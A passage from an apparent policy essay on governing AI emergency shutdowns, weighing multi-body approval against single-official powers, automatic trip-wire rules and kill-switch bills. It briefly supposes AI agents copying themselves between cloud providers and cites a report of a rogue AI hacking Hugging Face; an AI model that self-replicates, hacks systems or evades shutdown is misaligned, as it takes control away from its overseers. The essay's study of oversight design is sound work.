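| 5 | 72 hours | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring four of the five to approve a restriction, instead of three, makes abuse much less likely, but it adds a 14-hour delay and leaves 8% of real emergencies without a restriction. Requiring all five gives each of them a veto.

A single official with the same weaknesses would give in to 20% of abusive requests and miss 10% of real emergencies. The three-out-of-five group does better on both counts but is slower.

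These advantages disappear if the bodies are not independent. If a president can dismiss the heads of three of them, those three may vote as one, and the chance of abuse returns to 20%. The bodies would therefore need separate appointers, budgets and sources of advice. In the United States, the Supreme Court has ruled that Congress cannot take part in carrying out the laws, so a congressional committee probably could not hold a key.

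One compromise is to let a single official impose a restriction for 72 hours and require three of the five bodies to extend it. An abusive order could still do harm, but only for three days unless the bodies extended it. The FRONTIER Act also has a fast stage and a slower one, but the same secretary controls both. Divided control over access could also make an AI-enabled coup harder, since no single official could reserve the best models for allies.

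### When one person has to decide

11 September 2001 was Ben Sliney's first day as national operations manager of the Federal Aviation Administration. After hijackers had flown planes into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, he ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. Controllers guided about 4,500 of them to the ground. Sliney could not reasonably have waited ten hours for a third signature. He also had information that no single airline had, and if he had been wrong, the planes could have taken off again.

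Some AI emergencies could be similar. If agents were copying themselves between several cloud companies, each company would see only part of the problem, and all of them might have to cut the agents off at once. If officials discovered that a developer was about to publish a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, they could lift a delay that proved unnecessary, but they could not recall the model once it was published. The evidence might also come from a spy whose identity officials could not safely reveal to five separate bodies.

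Control can sometimes be fast without a central authority. If dangerous agents are running on one company's servers, that company can stop them faster than a minister can. Governments can also agree on automatic rules in advance. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% before mid-afternoon, and nobody has to decide whether the fall is serious enough to justify a halt. A similar rule could suspend an AI agent that suddenly contacted thousands of unfamiliar computers, although an attacker might learn to trigger it on purpose.

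In Britain too, Computer Weekly reports, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment in May that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the American version. This kind of control is a problem even for supporters who trust the present government, because the next one will inherit the switch.

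A sudden shutdown can also be dangerous if hospitals or power companies depend on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the secretary to consider this risk when writing the rules, including whether essential services could move to a backup or an earlier version. Companies would have to prepare and test those backups beforehand, because an official trying to stop an attack would not have time to arrange them.
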